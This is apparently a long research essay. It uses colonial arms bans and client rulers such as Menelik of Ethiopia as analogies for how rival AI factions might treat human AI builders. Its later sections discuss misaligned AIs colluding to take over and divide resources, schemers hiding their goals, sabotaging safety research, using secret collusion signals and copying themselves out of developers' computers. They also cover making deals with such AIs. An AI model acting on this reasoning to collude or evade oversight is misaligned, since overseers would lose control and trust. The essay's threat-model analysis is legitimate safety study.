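In 1888 and 1889, Britain, Germany, Italy and Portugal jointly blockaded the East African coast to keep out guns. *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (Brahm, 2021) traces a much wider ban to this blockade. The German government, which had arms sales and its own security to consider, drafted a control scheme, and a conference in Brussels adopted much of it. Brahm concludes that the ban served the empires' joint interests while they were competing for African territory. *Zoning Control* (2022) likewise calls the resulting treaty a necessary counterpart to the Berlin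 Conference, where the same powers had agreed five years earlier on rules for claiming that territory.

Seventeen governments signed the Brussels Act on 2 July 1890. A Briton and a German represented the Sultan of Zanzibar, one of the signatories, as well as their own governments. The Act, printed in U.S. Statutes at Large as *General Act—Slave Trade*, covers Africa from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south, roughly from the southern Sahara to the Limpopo river. Importers there had to put all guns in government warehouses. Officials could release rifles and breech-loaders, whole or in pieces, only to government forces and a few people with permits. They could release flintlock muskets and ordinary gunpowder for sale, but not in regions where the slave trade continued.

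The flintlocks that the empires let Africans have were generations out of date by 1890. Africans could use them to hunt or to fight one another, but they could not match a European army's guns. AI factions might similarly let humans have old or weak models, because a faction has less to gain by cheating on a partial ban than on a total one.

The Act's stated purpose was to protect Africans, on the grounds that guns fed slave raids and wars between African peoples, and that the population could not survive unless the powers restricted the gun trade. Guns did play a large part in slave raiding, so this was more than a pretext, but the ban also made Africa easier to conquer. AI factions could make a similar case for stopping humans from building AI, since a badly built AI might well endanger humans too.

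The Act also dealt with rivalry among its members. A coastal colony could not normally refuse to let arms through to another member's inland territory if that member's government certified that they were for its own forces or for named people, and not for sale. Members also had to tell each other about the gun traffic and the permits they issued. The arms rules ran for twelve years, and then for two years at a time unless a member objected.

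### How Menelik got his rifles

Ethiopia lay inside the zone, and Italy had begun arming one of its rulers before the ban. Italy occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in 1885, encouraged by Britain, which wanted a counterweight to the French in nearby Djibouti. In January 1887 the Ethiopians killed a force of 500 Italians at Dogali. *Italian Colonialism (1887-1896)* (Negash, 2025) describes Italy's plan to take revenge by turning Menelik, king of the southern region of Shewa, against Emperor Yohannes IV.

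In October 1887 Italy signed a treaty with Menelik and gave him 5,000 rifles. The next year it lent him the money for 10,000 more, with 400,000 cartridges. Italy wanted him to attack Yohannes but would accept neutrality, while Menelik wanted Italy to do the fighting. Neither had to fight him, because Yohannes died in March 1889 in a battle against the Mahdists, an Islamic movement that ruled Sudan. Menelik claimed the throne, and in May he signed the Treaty of Wichale, which recognised him as emperor and gave Italy land in the north.

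The treaty's Amharic text allowed Menelik to use the Italian government to deal with other powers, while the Italian text required him to. Italy declared Ethiopia its protectorate, and Britain accepted this. According to Negash, Menelik understood what had happened only in October 1890, after Queen Victoria wrote that he should contact her through Italy. He told the European powers that he had put his country under nobody's authority, and in 1893 he announced that he was revoking the clause.

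In December 1891 the Italian military command at Massawa tried another client, exchanging oaths of loyalty with Yohannes's heir, Ras Mengesha, who was rebelling against Menelik. But the government in Rome still hoped to win Menelik back and had not approved the deal, so Mengesha got little from it. He submitted to Menelik in 1894. A human government might likewise get little from a deal with an AI faction that was also bargaining with a bigger client.

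Italy also asked the other powers to enforce the ban. *Baron Fava to Mr. Gresham* relays to the American government an appeal from Italy's foreign minister, Baron Blanc. Blanc accused Menelik of slave raiding on a huge scale and called on all signatories of the Brussels Act to stop arms from reaching Ethiopia. He also argued that the Act bound Menelik because he had asked Italy to represent him at the conference. In his letter, quoted in a footnote, Menelik welcomes reforms that the Christian powers might adopt, but also asks Italy to make sure that they don't deprive his state of "the necessary arms and ammunition".

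Menelik's membership may even have helped him buy guns, because the Act let arms pass through to an inland member's government. A British official paper in the Qatar Digital Library dates his joining to before August 1893. It acknowledges that Britain's handling of arms for Ethiopia might have broken an 1888 agreement with France, "at any rate until" Menelik joined, which suggests his membership made such shipments easier to defend.

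After Italy stopped selling guns to Menelik, the other powers kept selling, and he bought more from them. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, lists Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy as his suppliers and says that he deliberately used their rivalries. According to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*, Russia wanted to support another Orthodox Christian country, and France wanted to block Italian expansion in East Africa. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare reports an estimate that by 1896 Menelik's army may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loading rifles, mostly single-shot and no more than 30 years old. If so, the two early Italian deals supplied only about 15 percent of them.

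Some of these sales were made more for money than for strategy. The historian Jonathan Grant argues that European arms makers pursued their own profits, often against the wishes of their diplomats, and persuaded their governments that the sales would bring prestige and influence. If all the copies in an AI faction shared the same goals, the faction would have no private dealers of this kind, so a ban might be broken less often.

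On 1 March 1896 Menelik defeated the Italian army at Adwa. Italy had armed him as a client against another enemy, lost control of him within about three years, and then lost a war to him while his army still had many of the rifles Italy had supplied. Italy's rivals had made its position much worse by continuing to supply him. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler ever exploited the divisions among the Spanish invaders and ended up in control. Menelik did something close to this with the divisions among European states.

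### What the suppliers did after Adwa

Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence in the peace treaty. For the next decade, according to 1914-1918-online, Menelik avoided commitments and used the competition between Italy, Britain and France to Ethiopia's advantage. But the three powers began to settle their differences. In a treaty dated 13 December 1906, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1907), they agreed to control the arms trade into Ethiopia together.

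*Ambassador McCormick to the Secretary of State*, which the American ambassador sent to Washington, contains a translation of the terms under which three powers would control arms shipments to Ethiopia. Each power would watch its own ports and let arms through only if the Ethiopian government asked for them, named who would receive them, gave the type and quantity, and certified that they were not for resale. The three would also jointly press Menelik to ban the arms trade inside his country.

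Most of the other clauses dealt with smuggling on dhows, the small sailing ships of the Red Sea. French officials could now inspect British and Italian dhows in French waters, and British and Italian officials could inspect French dhows in theirs. Each government would send the others a yearly list of the dhows that could fly its flag, and the owners would have to mark them so that officials could recognise them from a distance. France had long objected to foreigners searching its ships, and still did in principle, but it made an exception for small boats close to shore. AI factions might similarly find it easier to let one another inspect their shipping than their data centres.

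Ethiopia could still buy weapons under this agreement, but only if its three neighbours let them through. In April 1913 a British minister told Parliament that France was stopping arms from crossing its territory, which had been their route to Ethiopia (Hansard, 1913). France was using a clause in the Brussels Act that allowed it to block them if unrest inland threatened its own colony.

Elsewhere, the empires had tightened the ban further. A protocol published by FCDO (1908) suspended all imports and sales of guns, ammunition and powder to Africans in one zone for four years. The suspension included flintlocks, which had previously been allowed.

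Ethiopia remained independent until Italy invaded again in 1935. That July, Britain stopped licensing arms exports to either country. The rule looked even-handed but hurt only Ethiopia, which, unlike Italy, did not make its own weapons.

### Native nations between rivals in North America

Rival empires armed native nations in eastern North America for much longer. By the 1640s, Dutch traders near what is now Albany were selling the Mohawks guns for beaver furs. The French in Canada at first sold guns mainly to native converts to Christianity. In 1649 the Mohawks and other members of the Iroquois confederacy, who were much better armed, broke up the Huron-Wendat nation, France's main trading partner. After that, France had to be less selective about whom it armed. The English took over the Dutch colony in 1664 and kept supplying the Iroquois. In 1701 the Iroquois made peace with France but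 kept their alliance with England.

This trade supports the commenter's view more than Kokotajlo's. Colonial governments passed laws against selling guns to native people, but a native nation that could reach another empire's traders could usually get guns anyway. The rival empires also had a strong reason to supply their allies, because they depended on native warriors for much of their fighting.

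In 1763 France lost the Seven Years' War and gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, most of them to Britain. No native nation took part in the negotiations. The British commander in North America, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut the gifts that native allies expected and restricted their supply of gunpowder, since he no longer had to outbid the French. That summer, nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio valley captured eight British forts. They failed to take Detroit, ran short of powder, and could not persuade the remaining French officers to help them. But the war caused Britain enough trouble that it restored much of the trade and many of the gifts, so the nations could win concessions by fighting even without a rival sponsor.

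After American independence, native nations could again choose between rival powers. Britain supplied those that resisted American settlement but would not risk a war for them. In 1794, an American army defeated a native coalition at Fallen Timbers, near Lake Erie. The survivors fled to a nearby British fort, but its garrison refused to let them in.

In the War of 1812, many of these nations fought on Britain's side. At the peace talks, Britain first demanded a native territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand. The treaty required the United States to restore the rights and possessions the nations had held in 1811. The Americans gave back hardly any land, and Britain did not force them to. Fifteen years after the treaty took effect, Congress passed a law to remove native nations west of the Mississippi.

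Both settlements fit Ruthenis's argument that the strong make deals with each other and exclude the weak. The nations recovered better after 1763 than after 1815, probably because Britain in the 1760s still wanted their furs and feared their raids. By 1815 the settlers greatly outnumbered them and mostly wanted their land. AI factions that had settled their quarrels could treat human clients either way, depending on whether the humans still had something to trade or could do much damage.

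### Cortés's allies

Clients may also fare badly when their side wins. Kokotajlo puts the army that took the Aztec capital in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a city that had sheltered Cortés after an earlier defeat. The Spaniards later took control of the whole region, breaking the treaties they had signed with those allies.

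Kokotajlo was not a historian and wrote this summary from encyclopedia articles, but the broken promises make sense given the Tlaxcalans' position. Once the Aztecs had fallen, Spain no longer needed the Tlaxcalans, who had no other European power in Mexico to turn to. The Spaniards who had come to arrest Cortés might have been an alternative, but he had beaten them and absorbed the survivors into his army. A human group that helps one AI faction destroy its last rival would likewise no longer be needed and would have no other faction to turn to.

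### Weapons and the means to make them

In all these cases, the clients received weapons or military help but hardly ever the means to make weapons. Menelik got rifles and cartridges, but the loan of 1888 paid for only 40 cartridges per rifle. He could use those up in a single battle, so he would need to keep buying. Native Americans cast their own bullets and learned to do many repairs, and some treaties gave them the services of a blacksmith, but they still bought their gun barrels and gunpowder from Europeans. The Tlaxcalans fought alongside Spaniards armed with guns and mostly used their own weapons.

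Tewodros II, an earlier emperor who reigned from 1855 to 1868, wanted Ethiopia to manufacture arms instead of buying them, according to United Nations University's *Firearms in rural and traditional ethiopia and human rights*. No empire had offered him a cannon foundry, and he set up his own at Gafat, where he forced European missionaries to cast the guns and train Ethiopians to do it. His reign ended when a British expedition defeated him, and Menelik's army still depended on foreign rifles a generation later.

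Sponsors sometimes kept even the skill of using a weapon to themselves. In the 1500s, the Ottomans and the Portuguese armed opposite sides in Ethiopia. A Muslim ruler, Ahmed ibn Ibrahim, nearly destroyed the Christian empire with muskets and cannon from an Ottoman governor. Portugal then sent the emperor about 400 soldiers with slightly more than 400 muskets, and the emperor won. Long afterwards, foreigners often fired the guns as well as supplying them, and as late as 1693 Turks served as the Ethiopian emperor's musketeers.

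Rifles are more like finished AI models than like the capacity to build them. Read that way, the colonial record suggests that rival AI factions would compete to give humans useful models, and that a ban on doing so would not fully hold. It gives almost no support to the idea that the factions would help humans build models of their own. France was willing to sell Menelik thousands of rifles to make trouble for Italy, but there is no sign that it offered him a rifle factory. Some nuclear suppliers went further and sold plants that could make bomb material.

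One reason for the difference may be that a rifle factory would have been of little use without steel, machine tools and trained workers. Samori Ture, who fought the French in West Africa for nearly two decades, had smiths who copied modern rifles by hand. They could not make nearly enough, and the French captured him in 1898. A human laboratory with skilled engineers but only a few hundred chips would have a similar problem.

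The comparison with rifles is also limited because a rifle can't help make another rifle, while a government with its own copy of a capable AI could use it to help design and train a new one. AI factions that wanted to let humans use AI without being able to build it would have to keep the models on their own servers or take the humans' chips away.

### Why the colonial record may mislead

Ethiopia was an exception, as other African rulers who bought European weapons lost. African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa* describes Asante soldiers in what is now Ghana who ran out of bullets and fired iron slugs from flintlocks against British machine guns. The kings of Dahomey, now part of Benin, bought German cannon but had no proper system for training people to use them, and France defeated them quickly. Menelik had advantages they lacked, including a large army and three rival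 powers with ports on his borders. Any one of those ports could keep him supplied. A ban would work much better against humans whose only neighbour was a single AI faction.

Menelik's skill also mattered. Ethiopian rulers had been buying guns and bargaining with foreigners for centuries, and *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (Caulk, 2009) credits both Yohannes and Menelik with mastering the new weapons. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it, because the Spaniards also had experience of conquest and diplomacy. Humans would be bargaining with AIs for the first time, and those AIs might understand them far better than any European understood Menelik.

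Guns also changed who held power among the Ethiopians. In 1809 the coastal region of Tigray had about 8,900 muskets, while the area around the imperial capital, Gonder, had little more than 1,000. Local princes with their own guns could defy the emperor, and the country broke into warring principalities. By sponsoring humans, AI factions might likewise strengthen whichever groups were easiest to reach, at the expense of the rest.

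Disease makes the colonial cases harder to interpret. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during Cortés's campaign, and epidemics had weakened native nations in North America before many of their wars with settlers. Ethiopia suffered a famine from 1888 to 1892 after a cattle plague killed more than 90 percent of its livestock. Negash traces the plague to animals the Italians had imported. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusions might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. It is still hard to tell how much of what happened to these peoples resulted from the deals Europeans made or broke.

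Because there were few Europeans, colonisers also needed local soldiers, guides, porters and hunters, and often paid them with guns. AI factions would lose this reason for arming human clients once robots could do the work.

France could also use Menelik to trouble Italy at very little risk to itself because Ethiopia was far from Paris. His rifles endangered the Italians in Eritrea and, at worst, a small French colony on the coast. A new AI could spread to its sponsor's own data centres, so a faction that used human builders against a rival would have much more to lose.

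## Could humans win a sponsor by what they offer, or by some AIs caring about them?

Menelik's suppliers armed him only while it suited them. Human builders would be safer with a sponsor whose help did not depend on a quarrel with another AI faction. They might find one if some AIs cared about people, or if people could offer something the other factions couldn't match.

### A coalition of AIs that partly care about humans

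A partially aligned AI gives human interests only some weight. For example, it might mainly want to fill the galaxy with telescopes, but also want people to live well. One commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* thinks such AIs would naturally take the same side, because caring somewhat about people would give them something obvious to unite around, although their other goals would differ. The commenter thinks completely misaligned AIs would have no common goal and would ally only to resist the first group. Ruthenis, who wrote the post, conceded that it had not answered the strongest argument of this kind.

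The commenter compares these coalitions to the two sides in the Second World War. The Allies united around democracy, while Germany and Japan allied out of necessity and would probably have fought each other if they had won. But the Allies included the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy and fought with them because they had a common enemy. Poland, whose invasion had brought Britain into the war, ended up under Soviet control. A partially aligned faction might also need a misaligned partner to win, and that partner could insist on a ban on human builders.

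The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a more general case in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes control, there is a 90 percent chance that it doesn't share them. If a large number survive, about a tenth will share them. Humans might survive if there were enough of these AIs. If there weren't, humans might still keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer than one, unless they fought long wars in which humans became civilian casualties.

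A handful of factions would make this much less reliable. If each of five factions independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 59 percent chance that none is, and only an 8 percent chance that two or more are. The chances may also not be independent. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which a misaligned AI takes over the world and kills everyone. In the 2025 discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he said the leading company's rival in the scenario would have misaligned AIs too, because it had raced just as hard.

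One friendly faction could break a ban on supplying human builders by itself, but it would have more trouble defending them. In the five-faction game, a lone defender could rule out a joint strike on a human laboratory only by inflicting losses of more than 80 on the other four. Two defenders would face three opponents that could save 60 by striking, so each defender would need to inflict losses of only 30. With three defenders, the figure falls to about 13 each. A second friendly faction could therefore be worth much more to humans than the first.

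### Protection without permission to build

A faction that cares about people might protect them without letting them build AI. Suppose protecting them reduces the faction's payoff by 1 and benefits humans by 100, while also letting them build reduces its payoff by 10 more and benefits humans by 50 more. A faction that weighs human benefits one twentieth as much as its own would protect people but stop them from building. It would let them build only if it weighed human benefits more than a fifth as much as its own. These numbers are invented, but letting humans build probably requires much more concern for them than protecting them does, because a new AI could harm the faction.

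A faction that cared deeply about humans might still refuse to back human builders, for the humans' own good. If nine in ten human-built AIs turn out misaligned, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, the next one would probably endanger people too. The faction could instead offer to build them a safe AI. It would have more reason to let humans build their own if it valued their freedom to choose as well as their health and comfort, or if its developers had trained it to obey a particular government.

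Humans might hope to build an aligned faction themselves, but their AI would have to survive long enough to become one. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main model, the first AI eliminates the second if preparing an attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a second AI that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence will survive. If an attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, it almost certainly won't. A new human-built AI would start far behind the established factions, so it would probably need one of them to guard it while it caught up.

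### Why would AIs collude with each other and not with humans?

The discussion of *AI 2027* also considered whether humans could win over an AI that didn't care about them. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had objected that the scenario let the leading AI's powers grow rapidly while everyone else's defences hardly improved. Lukas Finnveden replied that having several independent AIs might not help, since they could all be misaligned and collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson, Finnveden's co-author on *AI-Enabled Coups*, asked why they would collude with each other instead of with some human group. A single faction that sided with the humans could inform on all the others, and humans could openly offer it a deal.

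Finnveden favoured offering deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were widely deployed, wanted a lot of resources and were far smarter than humans. Finnveden thought such AIs would probably find a way to communicate with each other. Davidson agreed, but thought this would at best make bargaining with each other as easy as bargaining with humans. Ruthenis would disagree, having argued that AIs could exchange many more proposals with each other than with people.

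Finnveden also thought humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, and that giving away so much would be a serious loss. Davidson answered that some AIs might accept much less. If each extra unit of resources matters less to an AI than the last (diminishing returns), a modest amount could give it most of what it wants.

How much humans must offer also depends on how much the AI trusts each side's promises. Suppose three AIs could divide everything equally, and each thought their agreement was 90 percent likely to hold. Each would then expect to get 30 percent on average. If an AI thought humans were only 50 percent likely to keep their promise, humans would have to promise it more than 60 percent to win it over, and even more if it had diminishing returns.

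Davidson thought humans' promises might be more believable than other AIs' promises, because humans have legal institutions and intend to uphold them. AIs planning a takeover would be preparing to lie and break the law, so they would have less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. But Finnveden expected the AIs to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they didn't have to rely on promises. Established factions already have such power, since none can remove another, and they may be strong enough to ignore human courts. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger before AIs become that powerful.

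They also disagreed about whether humans could tell who was lying. If two factions accused each other of plotting against humans, humans might not understand the evidence. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Finnveden thought this would probably fail once AIs were capable enough, mainly because they would know things humans couldn't check, but also because they could hide a mistake in a very complicated argument. Davidson replied that some evidence is simple, such as proof that an AI tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Plotters could stick to schemes too complicated for an informer to explain, but that would limit what they could do.

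Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while humans might not. He still thought a few people could make a credible offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden thought it less than 50 percent likely that humans would offer a large share of future resources, even to prevent a takeover. He added that a few people would struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights or weapons without a government's help, though an AI that wanted less might settle for a large bitcoin wallet.

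They were discussing a time when humans still control armies and data centres and can shut down the AIs that an informer names. Humans could not shut down an established faction. An informer's evidence might then be worth more to a rival faction than to humans, and that faction could reward the informer without involving humans.

### Early AIs have less to gain by refusing

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* explains why weaker AIs are more promising partners. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals while it waits for a chance to pursue them. An early schemer has no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It can expect its developer to replace it with a more capable AI, which will probably have different goals. It could help that successor take over and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with an AI that doesn't exist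 yet, whereas humans can offer it a deal immediately.

Humans might offer to donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could use the money to support a cause, buy computing power to think about its own values, or eventually run copies of itself. In return, it would show researchers how it was misaligned, report security flaws, stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal the secret signals it used to collude with other AIs. The trustees would hold back most of the money until the world was stable and people could better check whether the AI had kept the deal.

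The AI would have good reasons to doubt this offer. It isn't a legal person and couldn't sue for payment. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what AIs see, so an AI may not be able to tell a real deal from a test. Negotiating would also be risky, because the AI might reveal its misalignment and by default would not remember the conversation. Humans could offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but an implausibly generous offer might make it more suspicious.

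*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) adds that the humans making a deal may not have the authority to offer what the AI wants. A company can't promise resources on behalf of future generations, and it could empty a bank account it had opened for an AI. Quick payments that the AI can verify and humans can't take back would avoid some of these problems. The time for making deals could also be short. If AI abilities jump suddenly, a developer may go straight from an AI it can control without payment to one it can't afford to pay.

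Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tried a small version of such a deal with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They gave it the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, and offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to let the model take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that paying an AI can win its cooperation.

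Developers might be able to train AIs to accept smaller offers. An AI that values every unit of resources equally and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe will cooperate only if humans offer it more than half the universe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have sharply diminishing returns to resources. In its main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1, so a 50 percent chance of takeover is worth at most 0.5 to it. If the AI believes humans are 51 percent likely to pay, an offer of $394, or about 10 cents a day, is worth slightly more than 0.5, so it cooperates.

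Such an AI would also be hard for a rival to bribe. If it thought another faction was only 50 percent likely to deliver, it would turn down even an offer of the whole universe. Forethought expects the AI to trust humans more, because they could build up a record of keeping their promises. But if a faction had the better record, no offer from humans could win the AI back. Nobody knows whether an AI that was cautious with small sums in training would stay cautious when it had a real chance to take over.

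The AIs that humans could most easily pay would be poor sponsors, because they would be too weak to defend a laboratory against established factions. They could still help, for instance by telling human builders about a hidden loyalty in the builders' model. An early AI that later joined a faction might also want to protect the people who owed it money, unless it had become strong enough to take the money itself.

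### When human groups bid against each other

Even a generous sponsor might not help all humans. Some AIs might care about the people of one country but not another, so two partially aligned factions could arm opposite sides of a human conflict. A misaligned faction might also equip one government to attack a rival faction's client, much as Italy tried to use Menelik against Yohannes.

Competition for a sponsor could leave even the winner worse off. Suppose a faction will equip only one of two neighbouring governments. Having its own AI is worth 10 to either government, but a government loses 5 if its neighbour gets one instead, so each will bid up to 15. If the winning bid is nearly 15, perhaps in labour or control over power stations, both governments end up about 5 worse off than if neither had bid. They would do better if both refused the faction's offer, but each would fear that the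 other was negotiating secretly.

Division can also make humans easier to defeat. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between a movement that wants AI to assist people and one that wants AI to replace them. The second movement consists of companies and their supporters, not AI factions, but the mathematics applies to any two sides.

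The human side is divided into m equal parts and its opponent into n equal parts. The opponent's total strength is s times the human side's. One part from each side fights in each battle, and each part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The human side wins the conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and loses once it has lost m more than it has won. If x = sm/n, the human side's chance of winning a battle is 1/(1 + x), and its chance of winning the conflict is (1 − x^m)/(1 − x^(m+n)), or m/(m + n) if x is 1.

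The table gives the human side's chance of winning when its opponent is four times as strong.

| Parts on the human side | Opponent in 2 parts | Opponent in 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% |
| 2 | 6% | 39% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A united human side benefits greatly from facing ten separate opponents instead of two, but a human side split into four has almost no chance against either number. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is always best against a sufficiently strong opponent, but division can be better against a weaker one. If the opponent has half the human side's strength and is split into two, humans have an 80 percent chance of winning if they are also split into two and 76 percent if united, because a divided side can lose more battles before it loses the conflict.

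In the model, the human side unites only if every member agrees. Each member would give up c once to unite and gain b in every future period if its side won. With a discount rate r, a member agrees only if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by b/(e^r − 1), is at least c. In the first column, going from two parts to one raises the chance of winning by about 8 percentage points, so with r at 0.1, b must be at least 1.25 times c for a member to agree.

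People may refuse because they discount the future heavily, underestimate the harm of losing, or think the opponent is too strong to beat or too weak to worry about. A member may also expect to benefit if its own side loses, which makes b negative and which Park and Tegmark call collaborationism. An AI faction could create it by promising one government a privileged position after the others had lost. If ten governments all had to agree to a plan and each had a 10 percent chance of accepting such a promise, the chance that at least one vetoed the plan would be 65 percent.

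The veto may make this kind of interference look easier than it is, since nine governments could go ahead without the tenth. The model also has no outside sponsors and doesn't let anyone switch sides during the conflict, although switching sides is one of the main ways humans could gain from rivalry among AIs. Park and Tegmark support the model with examples of military campaigns and corporate publicity, which illustrate the idea but don't test the numbers.

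A united humanity could ask a sponsor for more, because human groups wouldn't be bidding against each other. But one AI project backed by every government would probably be stronger than several rival projects, so more AI factions would fear it and might join a ban. Governments could try to reduce that fear by letting every faction inspect the project, but factions that objected to any newcomer would still want to stop it.
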